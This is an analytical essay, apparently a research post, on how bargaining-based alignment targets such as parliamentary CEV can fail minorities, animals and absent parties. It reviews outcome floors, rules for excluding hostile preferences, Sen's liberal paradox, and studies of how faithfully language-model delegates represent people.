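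Delegates who do believe in the draw could also lose to the fanatics by splitting their votes. They see no need to unite behind one plan, because dividing their votes between two similar plans doesn't reduce the combined chance that one of them will win. Suppose three of 100 delegates vote for punishment and the other 97 divide their votes among 49 slightly different plans, with at most two votes each. Punishment then has the most votes and wins. Commenters in the online discussion suggested avoiding problems with plurality voting by holding only two-way votes, letting delegates approve several options, or eliminating options one at a time. Any of these could prevent this outcome, but the fanatics would keep their bargaining power as long as the delegates expected a draw.

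### Sincere wishes and threats

In a comment quoted in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, Bostrom wanted to stipulate that delegates would not use blackmail, but admitted that he had not fully specified what that meant.

On one workable definition, a delegate makes a threat if it says it will do something harmful that it would not want to do if this could influence nobody. Suppose 1% of people are merely selfish, and their delegates announce that they will torture everyone if they win the draw, unless the others make concessions now. Torture would do nothing for the people these delegates represent, so a rule against threats would make them vote for their real favourite, a future in which those people own everything. If that future is worth 0 to the others, the draw is worth 0.99 to the others, who would give up at most 1% of their value to avoid it,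 rather than everything, as they would have under the threat.

The rule does nothing about sincere fanatics. A fanatic's delegate votes for the maximum punishment because the fanatic wants it more than anything else, just as a vegan's delegate votes to protect animals. It would vote the same way if it couldn't talk to the other delegates, and it doesn't need to threaten them because they can work out what will happen if it wins. To stop it, the rules would have to restrict what people may want from the AI, not just how their delegates bargain. Cederborg's proposed repair does this by ignoring most hostile wishes about a person unless that person approves of counting them.

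Attempts to make threats worthless face a similar difficulty. A designer could tell every delegate to count any outcome worse than the draw as equal to it, so that threatening something worse would achieve nothing. But the fanatics' dictatorship is already one of the draw's possible results, so the instruction does not remove it.

People could also come to sincerely want what they would otherwise only threaten. If they knew in advance that an AI would give more to those who wanted others to suffer, selfish people would gain by learning to hate, and movements by teaching their children to hate. Idealisation might undo such changes, or the AI could use people's values as they were before anyone announced the rule. But if the hatred survived reflection, a test of sincerity would not reveal how it started.

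### Without the lottery

Removing the random draw takes leverage away from a small group of fanatics, because 1% of the votes can't beat a united 99%. But it also gives a solid majority unchecked power again.

The draw gives only limited protection against such a majority. If 51% of delegates want an outcome worth −100 to the other 49%, the formula gives the minority 0.49 − 51 = −50.51, so the majority could still demand an outcome about half as bad for the minority as the worst it can do. But the draw does give the majority something to lose. Suppose its favourite plan is worth 1 to it, hurting the minority accounts for only 0.01 of this, and it gets 0 if the minority wins. It would be far better off with 0.99 for certain than with a 51% chance of 1. Nash's solution, with equal weight for each person, would remove the harm entirely and leave the majority everything else.

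Even with the draw, a majority might take back its power by proposing a successor AI that represented only its own members. A participant in two Boston workshops on the parliamentary model reported in the online discussion that none of the voting systems they tried reliably prevented this. The draw gives delegates a reason to promise in advance not to support such proposals. But a delegate may refuse if it expects to be able to exclude its opponents before they can exclude it.

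A compromise would be to use the draw only some of the time. Suppose the delegates expect the draw to decide the outcome with probability ε, and otherwise expect the option with the most votes to win. A small group of fanatics facing a united majority can then demand up to εp(1 + H), because the draw that gives them power is less likely. A solid majority of 51% will give up at most 0.49ε to avoid a failure to agree.

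| Chance that the draw decides, ε | Most that 1% of fanatics can demand, H = 100 | Most that a solid 51% would give up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | Everything | 49% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 1.01% | 0.49% |
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |

For these numbers, a 10% chance looks like a reasonable compromise. It limits the fanatics to about a tenth of the others' value, and a majority that values the harm at only 1% of its plan would still give it up rather than have no deal. Nash's solution would again remove the harm entirely, but a majority that could dictate its terms would reduce it only from 100 to about 95.

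This bargain gets worse as H grows. At H = 10,000, limiting the fanatics to a tenth would require lowering the probability of a draw to about 0.1%, and the majority would then give up at most 0.05% of its value to avoid failure. A designer can't know H in advance, and it may be enormous, so no fixed probability is safe against both the fanatics and the majority.

Capping the stakes works better, because it limits the loss directly. If no winner of the draw could push anyone below −10, a group of 1% could demand at most 0.01 × (1 + 10), or 11% of the others' value, however much harm it wanted to do. With a limit of 0, it could demand only 1%. The cap would have to apply to every option on the ballot, because if it applied only to the imaginary draw, the delegates could still vote for something worse. A hostile majority could also still do as much harm as the cap allows. With a limit of −10,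 the draw would be worth −4.61 to a minority of 49%, and if the two sides failed to agree, the majority would win the vote and could push the minority down to −10.

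## Limits on outcomes and on which preferences count

A floor removes the worst outcomes before the delegates bargain, and capping the stakes of a random draw is one use of it. A designer could also exclude some of the delegates' preferences, such as the fanatics' wish to see heretics punished.

### What a floor guarantees

Suppose every permitted plan leaves Ann with at least 8 units of utility, and so does the fallback. The result must be one or the other, so Ann ends with at least 8 whatever the delegates do. If she has 10 now, she can lose at most 2. This limit doesn't depend on the quota, the proposer or the coalition, so it holds under any voting rule. If a plan includes a lottery, the floor has to apply to every possible result, because a floor on the average result would still allow the plan to ruin one person in five picked at random.

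People whose votes nobody needs often end up exactly at the floor, so its level often determines how much they keep. With a floor of 15 units per person, the permanent agenda setter who took everything in three rounds would finish with 55 units instead of 100. B, C and D would have 15 each, down from 40, 30 and 20.

The fallback has to respect the floor too. In an earlier example, a majority and a minority had utilities that added up to 10, and failed talks would have left them with 0 and −20. The Nash bargaining solution then gives the minority the following:

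| A floor of 0 applies to | Minority, if the talks succeed | Minority, if they fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −5 | −20 |
| Plans only | 0 | −20 |
| Plans and the fallback | 5 | 0 |

If the floor also applies to the fallback, the minority no longer has to fear −20, and the split is even again. But if the fallback is the world without the AI, a designer can't promise that everyone will stay above the floor. The AI would have to act even when the talks fail, for example by keeping everyone fed and safe. It would also have to refuse to build a successor that ignored the floor.

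### Who sets the floor, and in what units

Designers usually decide by themselves what limits to place on outcomes. *Bargaining Over Bias* criticizes this practice for the thresholds and harm weights in systems meant to be fair, and simulates 20 stakeholders negotiating them instead. It measures social welfare by the total satisfaction of those stakeholders, not by what happens to the people the system affects. Bargaining over a guaranteed minimum outcome also brings back the risk to minorities, because a majority that wants to harm a minority will bargain for a low minimum.

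*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues for a fixed floor based on external benchmarks, because a fair process among parties whose values violate the floor may endorse the violations. The paper accepts that its floor would rule out a vast array of actual human preferences. Whoever picks the benchmarks would in effect be a dictator over one part of the outcome. That is easier to accept for a floor that rules out torture and starvation than for one that sets everyone's income.

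The designer must also choose a unit for the floor. A floor set in utility doesn't require comparing utility between people, since the designer can describe a modest life and forbid any outcome that anyone ranks below it. But a fanatic may rank every world with happy heretics below that modest life, and then no plan can respect both the fanatic's floor and the heretics'. The same problem makes it hard to find plans that nobody would object to.

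A floor in resources or rights avoids this, because a fanatic's food and freedom don't depend on how heretics fare. But it may leave out much of what matters to people. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), which proposes giving people more say in decisions that affect them more, warns that measuring stakes in money can miss dignity, rights or irreversible harm, and that people may misreport their stakes strategically.

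Several floors can also be impossible to meet together. In the five-person example there are 80 units, including the surplus. A floor of 10 each leaves 30 units to bargain over, a floor of 16 permits only one plan, and a floor of 17 is impossible. *Projection Optimization* (2025) calls the highest attainable minimum the max-min value, though for language models it also subtracts a penalty for moving far from the original model. Unequal needs lower this value. If E is ill and needs 40 units to live as well as the others do on 10, bringing everyone up to that standard uses all 80. If E needs 41, the designer must decide in advance whose floor will go unmet.

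An AI that maximises average utility may leave some groups below their floors even when there are enough resources to meet every floor. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) makes this point about a developer with a limited budget for collecting people's feedback. It also shows that an objective with enough aversion to inequality leads to the allocation with the highest minimum, whatever positive weights the designer gave the groups.

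### Tests of floor-raising rules and weights

Most language models learn partly from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer. A variant called MaxMin-RLHF tries to raise the score of whichever group the model serves worst. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) examined it with a majority that wanted positive reviews and a minority that wanted concise ones. The minority's scores still fell as its share of the population shrank, and it needed a share of about 20% to come near parity with the majority. Presumably the model had too little data from a smaller minority to learn what it wanted. A floor for a small minority could fail in the same way if the AI has to estimate whether that minority is above it.

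Another approach gives groups explicit weights and adjusts them as disagreements appear. In *Negotiative Alignment*, Mushkani, Berard and Koseki (2025) studied how 35 Montreal residents, including wheelchair users, older people and LGBTQIA2+ people, judged public spaces. Some of them rated 20 streets from 1 to 4. The researchers wrote a program that starts with equal weights for six groups and shifts weight towards groups whose ratings are far from the current average. The program only did arithmetic on existing ratings, and the researchers left negotiation between language models for future work.

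Disabled participants rated one street's practicality at 1, while the other groups' ratings ranged from 3.2 to 4. The program raised the disabled group's weight from 17% to 32%, and the street's score fell from 3.23 to 2.89. When participants discussed the street themselves, they settled on 2.2.

The program, though, gives extra weight to groups whose ratings are far from the average, whether or not they are disadvantaged. On another street, LGBTQIA2+ participants rated inclusivity at 3, and every other group gave it 2 or less. Most of the extra weight went to the LGBTQIA2+ group, which was already the happiest, and the score rose from 2.07 to 2.22 after one adjustment. If that group had exaggerated and reported 4, the score would have been 2.57. Exaggerating would have raised the score about twice as much as under equal weights. Adjustable weights can draw attention to a minority's complaint,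 but unlike a floor, they don't guarantee the minority anything.

### Ignoring wishes about other people

Cederborg doubts that constraints on outcomes are enough. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, he argues that a clever AI that wanted to hurt someone called Steve would find ways around any limits placed on it. Even if Steve were entirely unselfish, the AI could make his life unbearable by attacking whatever he cared about, without ever touching his body or property. What the AI wants for Steve therefore matters most to him.

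*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* proposes a rule for this. The AI takes a preference about Steve into account only if at least one of two conditions holds:

- The preference counts as concern for Steve's well-being.
- Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account.

The same rule protects everyone else whose wishes the AI collects. The fanatics' wish to punish heretics fails both conditions, so their delegates can't vote for it. The delegates would vote for the fanatics' other wishes, and the heretics would no longer have to accept a lesser punishment to avoid a worse one. If those other wishes are only selfish, the fanatics have no more bargaining power than any other selfish group of their size, however cruel they are. The rule also stops the narrow majority that mildly wants to harm others, which no random draw can fully restrain.

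Ignoring people's preferences about how others are treated could also revive the proposal to allow only plans that leave nobody worse off. If the AI ignores a fanatic's objection to any AI that spares heretics when it works out who is worse off, the fanatic can no longer block every plan.

The rule about which preferences count does not prevent greed, which was the proposer's only motive for taking from others in the division game. Protecting people from both greed and cruelty therefore requires a floor on outcomes as well as this rule.

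Cederborg thinks the rule is incompatible with building an AI that does what a group wants. Suppose Dave likes to crack his knuckles, and everyone else wants the AI to change him so that he no longer does. They disagree about nothing else, all feel equally strongly, and have no views about personal autonomy. By any reasonable definition, the group wants the AI to change Dave, but an AI that follows the rule leaves him alone. Cederborg concludes that designers should give up on carrying out the group's will, since a group has no will until somebody picks a method for settling its disagreements.

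Philosophers and economists had proposed similar exclusions for adding up utilities. The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi argued in 1977 that social decisions should ignore clearly antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy and malice. He reasoned that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, so it can't require anyone to help one person hurt another. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, about what people get themselves, from external preferences, about what others get, and objected to counting external preferences even when they are kind. For example, if people who never swim support a new pool because they admire swimmers, counting their support gives each swimmer's interest extra weight.

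On a natural reading, the three positions treat these wishes as follows:

| Wish | Harsanyi | Dworkin | Cederborg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steve should suffer | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore |
| Steve should be healthy | Count | Ignore | Count |
| Dave should stop cracking his knuckles because it looks bad | Count, unless malice lies behind it | Ignore | Ignore, unless Dave approves |
| I should have Steve's land | Count, unless envy lies behind it | Count | Count |

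Dworkin didn't think a democracy could sort preferences this way, because a ballot doesn't show why someone voted as they did. He saw individual rights as the practical substitute, since they block the decisions that external preferences are most likely to drive. An AI that could read people's reasons might sort the preferences directly, but people would still need those rights if it sorted badly.

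A gentler option is to discount "nosy" preferences, meaning preferences like Alice's about how Bob should live when Bob disagrees. This may achieve almost nothing in a negotiation. A delegate in the random draw votes for its person's favourite plan, and if the fanatic can hurt heretics without giving up anything else, that plan includes hurting them as long as the wish has any weight above zero. Even a 99% discount would matter only if hurting heretics conflicted with something else the fanatic wanted, so the AI has to ignore the wish completely to protect them reliably.

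### Hard cases for the rule

Cederborg presents the rule as a family of designs and says that it removes the fanatics' threat under almost any common-sense reading of its terms. How it treats other wishes depends much more on the reading.

An inquisitor might sincerely want to torture a heretic to save the heretic's soul. If we judge concern by the inquisitor's idea of well-being, his preference for torture counts. If we judge it by the heretic's idea, that preference doesn't count, but then the AI also ignores a friend's wish that an addict stop taking drugs, unless the addict would agree on reflection.

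Parents' wishes for their children make the same problem harder. A parent who wants a child vaccinated is clearly showing concern. By their own standards, so is a parent who wants the child to keep the family's religion. Asking what the child would approve of as an adult may not settle the matter, because the answer might depend on whether the child was raised in the religion. Somebody has to act as a guardian, and the rule doesn't determine who.

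The rule still allows punishment that protects people or deters crime. A murderer wouldn't approve of a prison sentence, but the neighbours' wish to be safe is a wish about themselves. If prison is the best way to keep them safe, the AI can use it without counting anyone's wishes about the murderer. A wish that the murderer should suffer because murderers deserve it would not count, so the rule excludes retribution. Many people would probably still consider retribution just after careful reflection.

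The rule is hardest to apply to wishes about society as a whole. Some people want to live in a country without extreme wealth, or one where everybody shares their faith. If the AI judges a wish by its wording, a fanatic can get around the rule by asking for "a world without heresy", which doesn't mention heretics. If the AI judges a wish by its effects, nearly every wish counts as being about other people, since even a wish for a quiet street affects what the neighbours may do. People with the same ideal could live together by consent, which would satisfy many of them but not those who want the whole world to conform.

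The rule doesn't cover animals unless the designer includes them. A wish to hurt pigs would pass, because pigs aren't among the individuals whose wishes the AI collects. A vegan's wish that farmers stop killing pigs might not pass, because it concerns farmers, who disapprove. It would pass if the AI classified it as a wish about pigs, so what happens to the pigs could depend on how the AI classifies the wish.

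The rule has a similar gap for cruelty towards newly created minds. In Cederborg's example of a lesser punishment, a fanatic wants the AI to hurt a heretic by tormenting new minds that the heretic cares about. The rule removes this wish because it is about the heretic. But the rule would not remove the wish of a sadist who has never heard of Steve and wants to torment new minds for fun, even though Steve would also suffer if he cared about them.

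Giving Steve a say over everything he cares about would close that gap, but the same rule would give a fanatic a say over other people's religion because he cares deeply about it. Protecting the new minds directly works better because it doesn't depend on whether anyone else cares about them.

### When private choices conflict with unanimity

Dave's case sets one person against everyone else. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen found a conflict between personal freedom and wishes that everybody shares. Sen's starting point was that society should let people choose pink walls, or sleep on their backs, even if a majority objects. His theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings of outcomes into a social choice, and it shows that no such rule can meet three conditions together:

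- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for any set of rankings.
- **Pareto principle:** if everyone prefers one outcome to another, so does society.
- **Minimal liberalism:** at least two people each have at least one pair of outcomes between which their own preference decides.

*Lewd and Prude* (2009) recounts Sen's example of two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of a book. Prude would like nobody to read it but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it but would enjoy corrupting Prude even more.

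| | Prude | Lewd |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best | Nobody reads | Prude reads |
| Middle | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Worst | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

If Lewd may decide whether to read the book, "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads". If Prude has the same freedom, "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads". But both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads". Each outcome therefore ranks below another, so society has no best choice.

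The conflict can arise even when the two private choices share no outcome. In a lecture, Geist (2009) presents a proof with four separate outcomes, P, Q, R and S. Ann decides between P and Q, and Ben between R and S. From best to worst, Ann ranks the outcomes S, P, Q, R, and Ben ranks them Q, R, S, P. Ann's right puts P above Q, and Ben's puts R above S. Both prefer Q to R and S to P, so the combined ranking is a cycle in which every outcome ranks below another.

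Delegates who bargained over everything would never settle on "Lewd reads", because both prefer "Prude reads". But if each person makes their own choice, the outcome is "Lewd reads". Designers can therefore guarantee private spheres or guarantee an outcome to which no available alternative is unanimously preferred, but not both for every set of preferences.

Cederborg's rule avoids the conflict by restricting which preferences count. If their wishes about each other are ignored, Lewd wants to read the book and Prude doesn't, so Lewd reads it. But the AI then refuses something both people want. Geist notes the deeper objection that discarding preferences because of the reasons behind them calls the whole idea of collective choice into question. Those reasons are also hard to establish. For example, Prude might not want Lewd to read the book simply out of fear of how Lewd will behave afterward.

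Another hope is that people will turn out to have no such preferences, perhaps after idealisation. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that republicans can't easily solve the problem by restricting preferences in this way. Republicans, in the philosopher Philip Pettit's sense, want freedom not to depend on other people's goodwill. If a heretic is safe only because every fanatic happened to stop hating heretics, the heretic's freedom still depends on the fanatics' goodwill.

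### Letting people trade their rights

The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people could choose not to exercise a right. As Geist explains, Prude does better by giving up the right not to read the book. Prude reads it, Lewd doesn't, and both prefer this to the outcome when each insists on their rights.

The private spheres become the fallback in bargaining. If the talks fail, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, so any deal has to leave both of them better off than that. The second part of Cederborg's rule could allow the same trade, since Prude might approve of the AI counting Lewd's wish about him if it also counts his wish about Lewd. The designer decides whether approval may depend on such conditions.

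Trading resolves the conflict between two people who are free to refuse, but it protects a minority less well when others control something the minority needs. Suppose a majority can divide a surplus without D's vote and offers D 6 units to give up a religion that is worth 5 to D. D accepts, for a net gain of 1. An equal share of the surplus would have given D the same 6 units without conditions.

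Enforcement can also intrude on the sphere the right was meant to protect. To make sure Prude reads the book, someone has to watch him. An AI could do this cheaply, which would make such contracts more common. Designers could let people trade minor rights, and take them back later, but forbid them to sell the most basic ones, such as freedom from torture. This would block some trades that both sides want, but the loss seems small compared with the danger that a majority could buy those rights from people in no position to refuse.

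### Where a person's sphere ends

All of these protections need a line between Steve's affairs and everyone else's. In a 2022 series of essays on "boundaries", the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that utility theory lacks a concept for such lines. His examples include a cell's membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a yard and a national border. In a later essay, he describes a boundary as something that separates an inside from an outside, so that each affects the other almost entirely through the boundary. The proposal is conceptual, and he didn't test it on bargaining agents.

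A bargaining rule could forbid plans that cross anyone's boundary without their consent, or it could keep everyone's boundaries intact if bargaining fails. Either way, an AI could protect people without knowing everything they want, and a fanatic couldn't block a plan merely by hating what happens inside a heretic's home. But boundaries don't protect what people care about outside them, so an AI could torment the new minds in Cederborg's example without crossing the heretic's boundary.

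## People with no delegate, or an inaccurate one

The new minds in Cederborg's example couldn't object to being tormented, because nobody would bargain for them. Quotas, vetoes and fallbacks all work by giving power to delegates, so they protect only people who have a delegate.

### Shifting costs onto a sixth party

In the earlier example, five people own 10 units each. Suppose each has a delegate with a veto, while a sixth party, F, also owns 10 units but has no delegate. The five can agree on a clean project that creates 30 units, or on a dirty one that creates 31 but makes F lose 100.

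| Outcome | Each of A to E | F | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agreement | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Clean project | 16 | 10 | 90 |
| Dirty project | 16.2 | −90 | −9 |

All five delegates prefer the dirty project, which gives each of the five an extra 0.2. It is a Pareto improvement among them, and the Nash bargaining solution selects it because F's loss doesn't enter the product it maximizes. No delegate's vote would change if that loss rose from 100 to a million, so unanimity permits unbounded harm to F.

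With a delegate and a veto, F could block the dirty project. An equal split of the clean project's 30 units would leave each of the six with 15. Each of the original five would lose 1.2 units by admitting F, so a designer can't safely let them decide who gets a delegate.

Several kinds of beings could be in F's position. Future people can't vote on the world they will inherit. Young children might have delegates, but somebody else would have to decide what those delegates should want. Animals can't instruct a delegate. Some AI systems may have experiences that matter morally, and a plan could involve creating enormous numbers of them as workers.

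### Relying on other people's concern

Some of the five delegates may still care about F. Suppose A minds each unit that F loses as much as losing w units itself. If the delegates can compensate one another, the dirty project is worth 31 − 100w to the five together and the clean one is worth 30. They choose the clean project if w is above 0.01, so even slight concern from one delegate is enough. But if the dirty project created 50 units, w would have to be above 0.2, so slight concern protects F only when the five have little to gain by harming F.

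Other people's concern for those without a delegate protects them less when the fallback already includes the harm. Under unanimity, anyone who profits from factory farming could veto its abolition, and people who care about animals would have to compensate them to get their agreement. The Arbital entry expressed optimism that vegans could protect animals because others would gain little from hurting them. So far, though, people have accepted a great deal of animal suffering for cheaper or tastier food. Reflection might change that, but a designer would be relying on a change that might not happen.

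People can also care about the wrong thing. Someone who loves wilderness might want to spread it to other planets, which would also spread the starvation and parasites that wild animals live with.

### Should they have delegates?

One argument for giving animals delegates is an analogy with a negotiation in which only men have delegates. Men might decide on reflection to treat women as equals, and their delegates would then vote accordingly. Few people would accept this arrangement, because women would have no protection if men decided otherwise. Leaving animals without delegates similarly relies on people deciding to treat them well, which is less certain because people generally care less about other species than about each other.

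Defenders of CEV can reply that idealised humans will give animals a say if they deserve one. But that leaves the decision with the people who would have to share, like the five who would each lose 1.2 units by admitting F.

Giving delegates to animals, AI systems or possible future people raises practical problems, even for someone who is sure that animals matter. Animals far outnumber people, so one delegate each would give insects a majority, or trillions of vetoes if decisions had to be unanimous. Any smaller weight would be the designer's choice. An animal's delegate would also express a guardian's theory of what is good for the animal. If AI systems had delegates, anyone who could copy a system could create extra votes. Which future people exist depends on the plan chosen, so delegates for possible people might push to create as many of them as they can.

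A floor avoids most of these problems because it can cover beings that have no vote. A floor of 0 for F would rule out the dirty project. The designer would still have to decide which beings count, but not how they would bargain. But the floor wouldn't give F any of the surplus.

### What counts as faithful representation

A delegate is little use to a person if it gets their wishes wrong. Suppose E owns a farm worth 10 to E. E's delegate assumes it is worth 4, as it would be to most people, and sells it for 5. Every delegate consents to the deal, yet E loses half the value of what E owned.

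*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines a delegate as faithful if it leads to the same collective outcome as the person would have, or to one worth the same to the participants on average. The delegate doesn't have to use the person's words.

They tested this with records of 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a joint statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models to write each person's criticism from their original opinion. Using these delegates in place of people hardly reduced the people's agreement with the final statement, as estimated by another model.

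But when the researchers replaced only one person in a group, an AI judge found little difference between the final statements, even when the replacement was a small model with no special training. Jarrett and colleagues attribute this to the mediator, which tends to disregard unusual criticisms. If the group ignores someone, that person's delegate can say almost anything and still pass a test based on outcomes. Their full definition reduces this problem by measuring the largest discrepancy across a range of procedures, but the experiment used only one. A better test for minorities would include decisions in which the represented person's vote changes the result.

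### Delegates that sound alike

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate for their users. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes and can then join discussions on its own. It writes an opinion for the user and ranks joint statements proposed by the agents. By May 2026, the platform had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

The researchers measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, using a score on which texts with the same meaning get about 1:

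| How the agent produced the opinion | Opinions | Mean similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From its notes, without consulting the user | 766 | 0.745 |
| On a system outside the platform | 107 | 0.747 |
| After interviewing the user on the topic | 33 | 0.649 |

In one discussion, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". A plausible explanation is that the language model falls back on its own usual answer when the notes don't settle a question. This does little harm to people who hold the usual view, but it could leave unusual views unrepresented. Suppose ten of 100 people oppose a plan that needs 91 votes. They can block it, but if even one of their delegates gives the usual answer instead, and that answer favors the plan, it passes.

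The similarity scores don't prove that the agents misrepresented anyone. Low and colleagues didn't check the opinions against what users thought, and users who agree should get similar opinions. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people who chose to give those interviews may already have had more distinctive views.

Unusual views can also get lost after a delegate has expressed them, if the other delegates read only a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models as summarisers. For each of two questions, 1,000 Americans wrote an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most people's. A model trained on human ratings scored, from 0 to 1, how well the summaries represented each opinion. Opinions from self-identified minorities scored lower, by up to 0.08 on a question about tariffs and by about 0.02 on an open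 question about AI. Randomly chosen groups differed from everyone else by only 0.001 to 0.002. The model's scores agreed only moderately with human ratings, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction was consistent.

### Unequal advocates and absent voters

Accurate delegates can still differ in how much they achieve. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) reported on agents that represent people in discussions of AI policy. When agents for simulated people drafted policies in free text, they agreed at the first opportunity, so the researchers had groups of five divide a fixed budget among four priorities, in 5,947 discussions.

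Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. They also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on certain models. In a repeat using only Google's Gemini models, the final budget was about 6 percentage points closer to a simulated person's wishes if that person had an agent in the group. Switching from the most to the least cooperative instructions brought it about 3 points closer. People who don't know how to instruct a delegate, or can't afford a good one, could therefore lose influence even if their delegate understands them perfectly.

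The researchers also had 746 Americans try three procedures: joining a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent instead, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Participants generally thought their agents were accurate, though one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". These ratings don't show how a real minority would fare, because the other members of each discussion were simulated.

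Delegates can help minorities by voting on behalf of absent members. Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, simulated 14 majority and 6 minority voters over 50 rounds in each of 100 runs. Under the voting rules that favoured people who had lost earlier votes, absences generally lengthened losing streaks and made influence less equal. Delegates trained on each voter's past choices brought both measures close to their full-turnout levels, unless voters were absent more than about half the time.

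The delegates could restore only what the voting rule would have given the minority at full turnout. Under a rule that chose the most popular option, absences sometimes helped the minority, probably because many majority voters happened to be away at once. Accurate delegates would remove that advantage. The test was also favourable to the delegates, because the simulated voters chose by the same kind of formula that the delegates were trying to learn.

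Real voters are harder to predict. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, found that language models' choices matched those of individual voters 84.5% of the time in US presidential elections, but less than 6% of the time in a Swiss city's vote on which projects to fund. Under proportional counting methods, the simulated results for the city were still about 70% consistent with the real ones. Bargaining offers less protection from individual errors, because someone whose delegate sells their farm too cheaply doesn't get it back when another delegate makes the opposite mistake.

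### Checking the delegates

Interviews about the decision at hand look like the most promising check. *HABERMOLT* found that agents with longer notes didn't write more distinctive opinions, so general background may not be enough. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) does cite research in which personal context made models more accurate and less biased. But bargaining produces options that no interview covered, so a delegate would have to keep asking its person new questions.

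People could also review what their delegates do. On Habermolt, users can edit their agent's opinions at any time, and a weekly email points them to an action that may misrepresent them. But only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the platform's own agents had revised an opinion. Some of the others were probably satisfied, but many may never have looked. Correcting an opinion doesn't change similar ones the agent has already submitted elsewhere, and if there were a single final vote, a correction made afterwards would be too late.

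A designer could require people to confirm every yes vote their delegate casts. With billions of people and a unanimity rule, though, somebody would always fail to reply, which would block the plan. It might be more practical to require confirmation only when a plan would leave the person worse off than today, but the delegate would first have to recognise the loss.

In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that AI should help people deliberate instead of replacing their judgment, partly because deliberation changes what people want. Parliamentary CEV can't simply adopt this advice, because its delegates represent idealised values. Fred, who wanted to murder Steve, would have complained that an idealised delegate voting to spare Steve had misunderstood him. A person may reject what such a delegate does because the delegate is wrong or because the person hasn't thought far enough.

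Audits can reveal errors that individual users miss. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, used two language models to predict how nearly 11,000 Americans voted in three presidential elections. About 85% of the predictions were right, but the predicted vote shares of some demographic groups were off by 10 points or more. Errors cancel out in a group's total only if they favour both parties equally.

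Asking the models repeatedly didn't fix this, and telling them to be fair could double a group's error. Removing education from the voter profiles cut Claude's largest error for any education group by 64%, but removing race raised the average error for racial groups by more than 40%, so auditors need to test each proposed fix separately.

Small groups are hard to audit. If 15% of individual predictions are wrong, the margin of error for a group of 30 people is about 14 points either way, enough to hide a 10-point bias. Auditors also have to know which groups to examine. In the study of summaries, there was less than 10% overlap between the people who considered their own views unusual and the people whose opinions a program classified as unusual.

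An audit also needs true answers to check the delegate's against. Voters can provide them by reporting how they voted, but there is no way to get them from chickens or from people who will be born in 2200.
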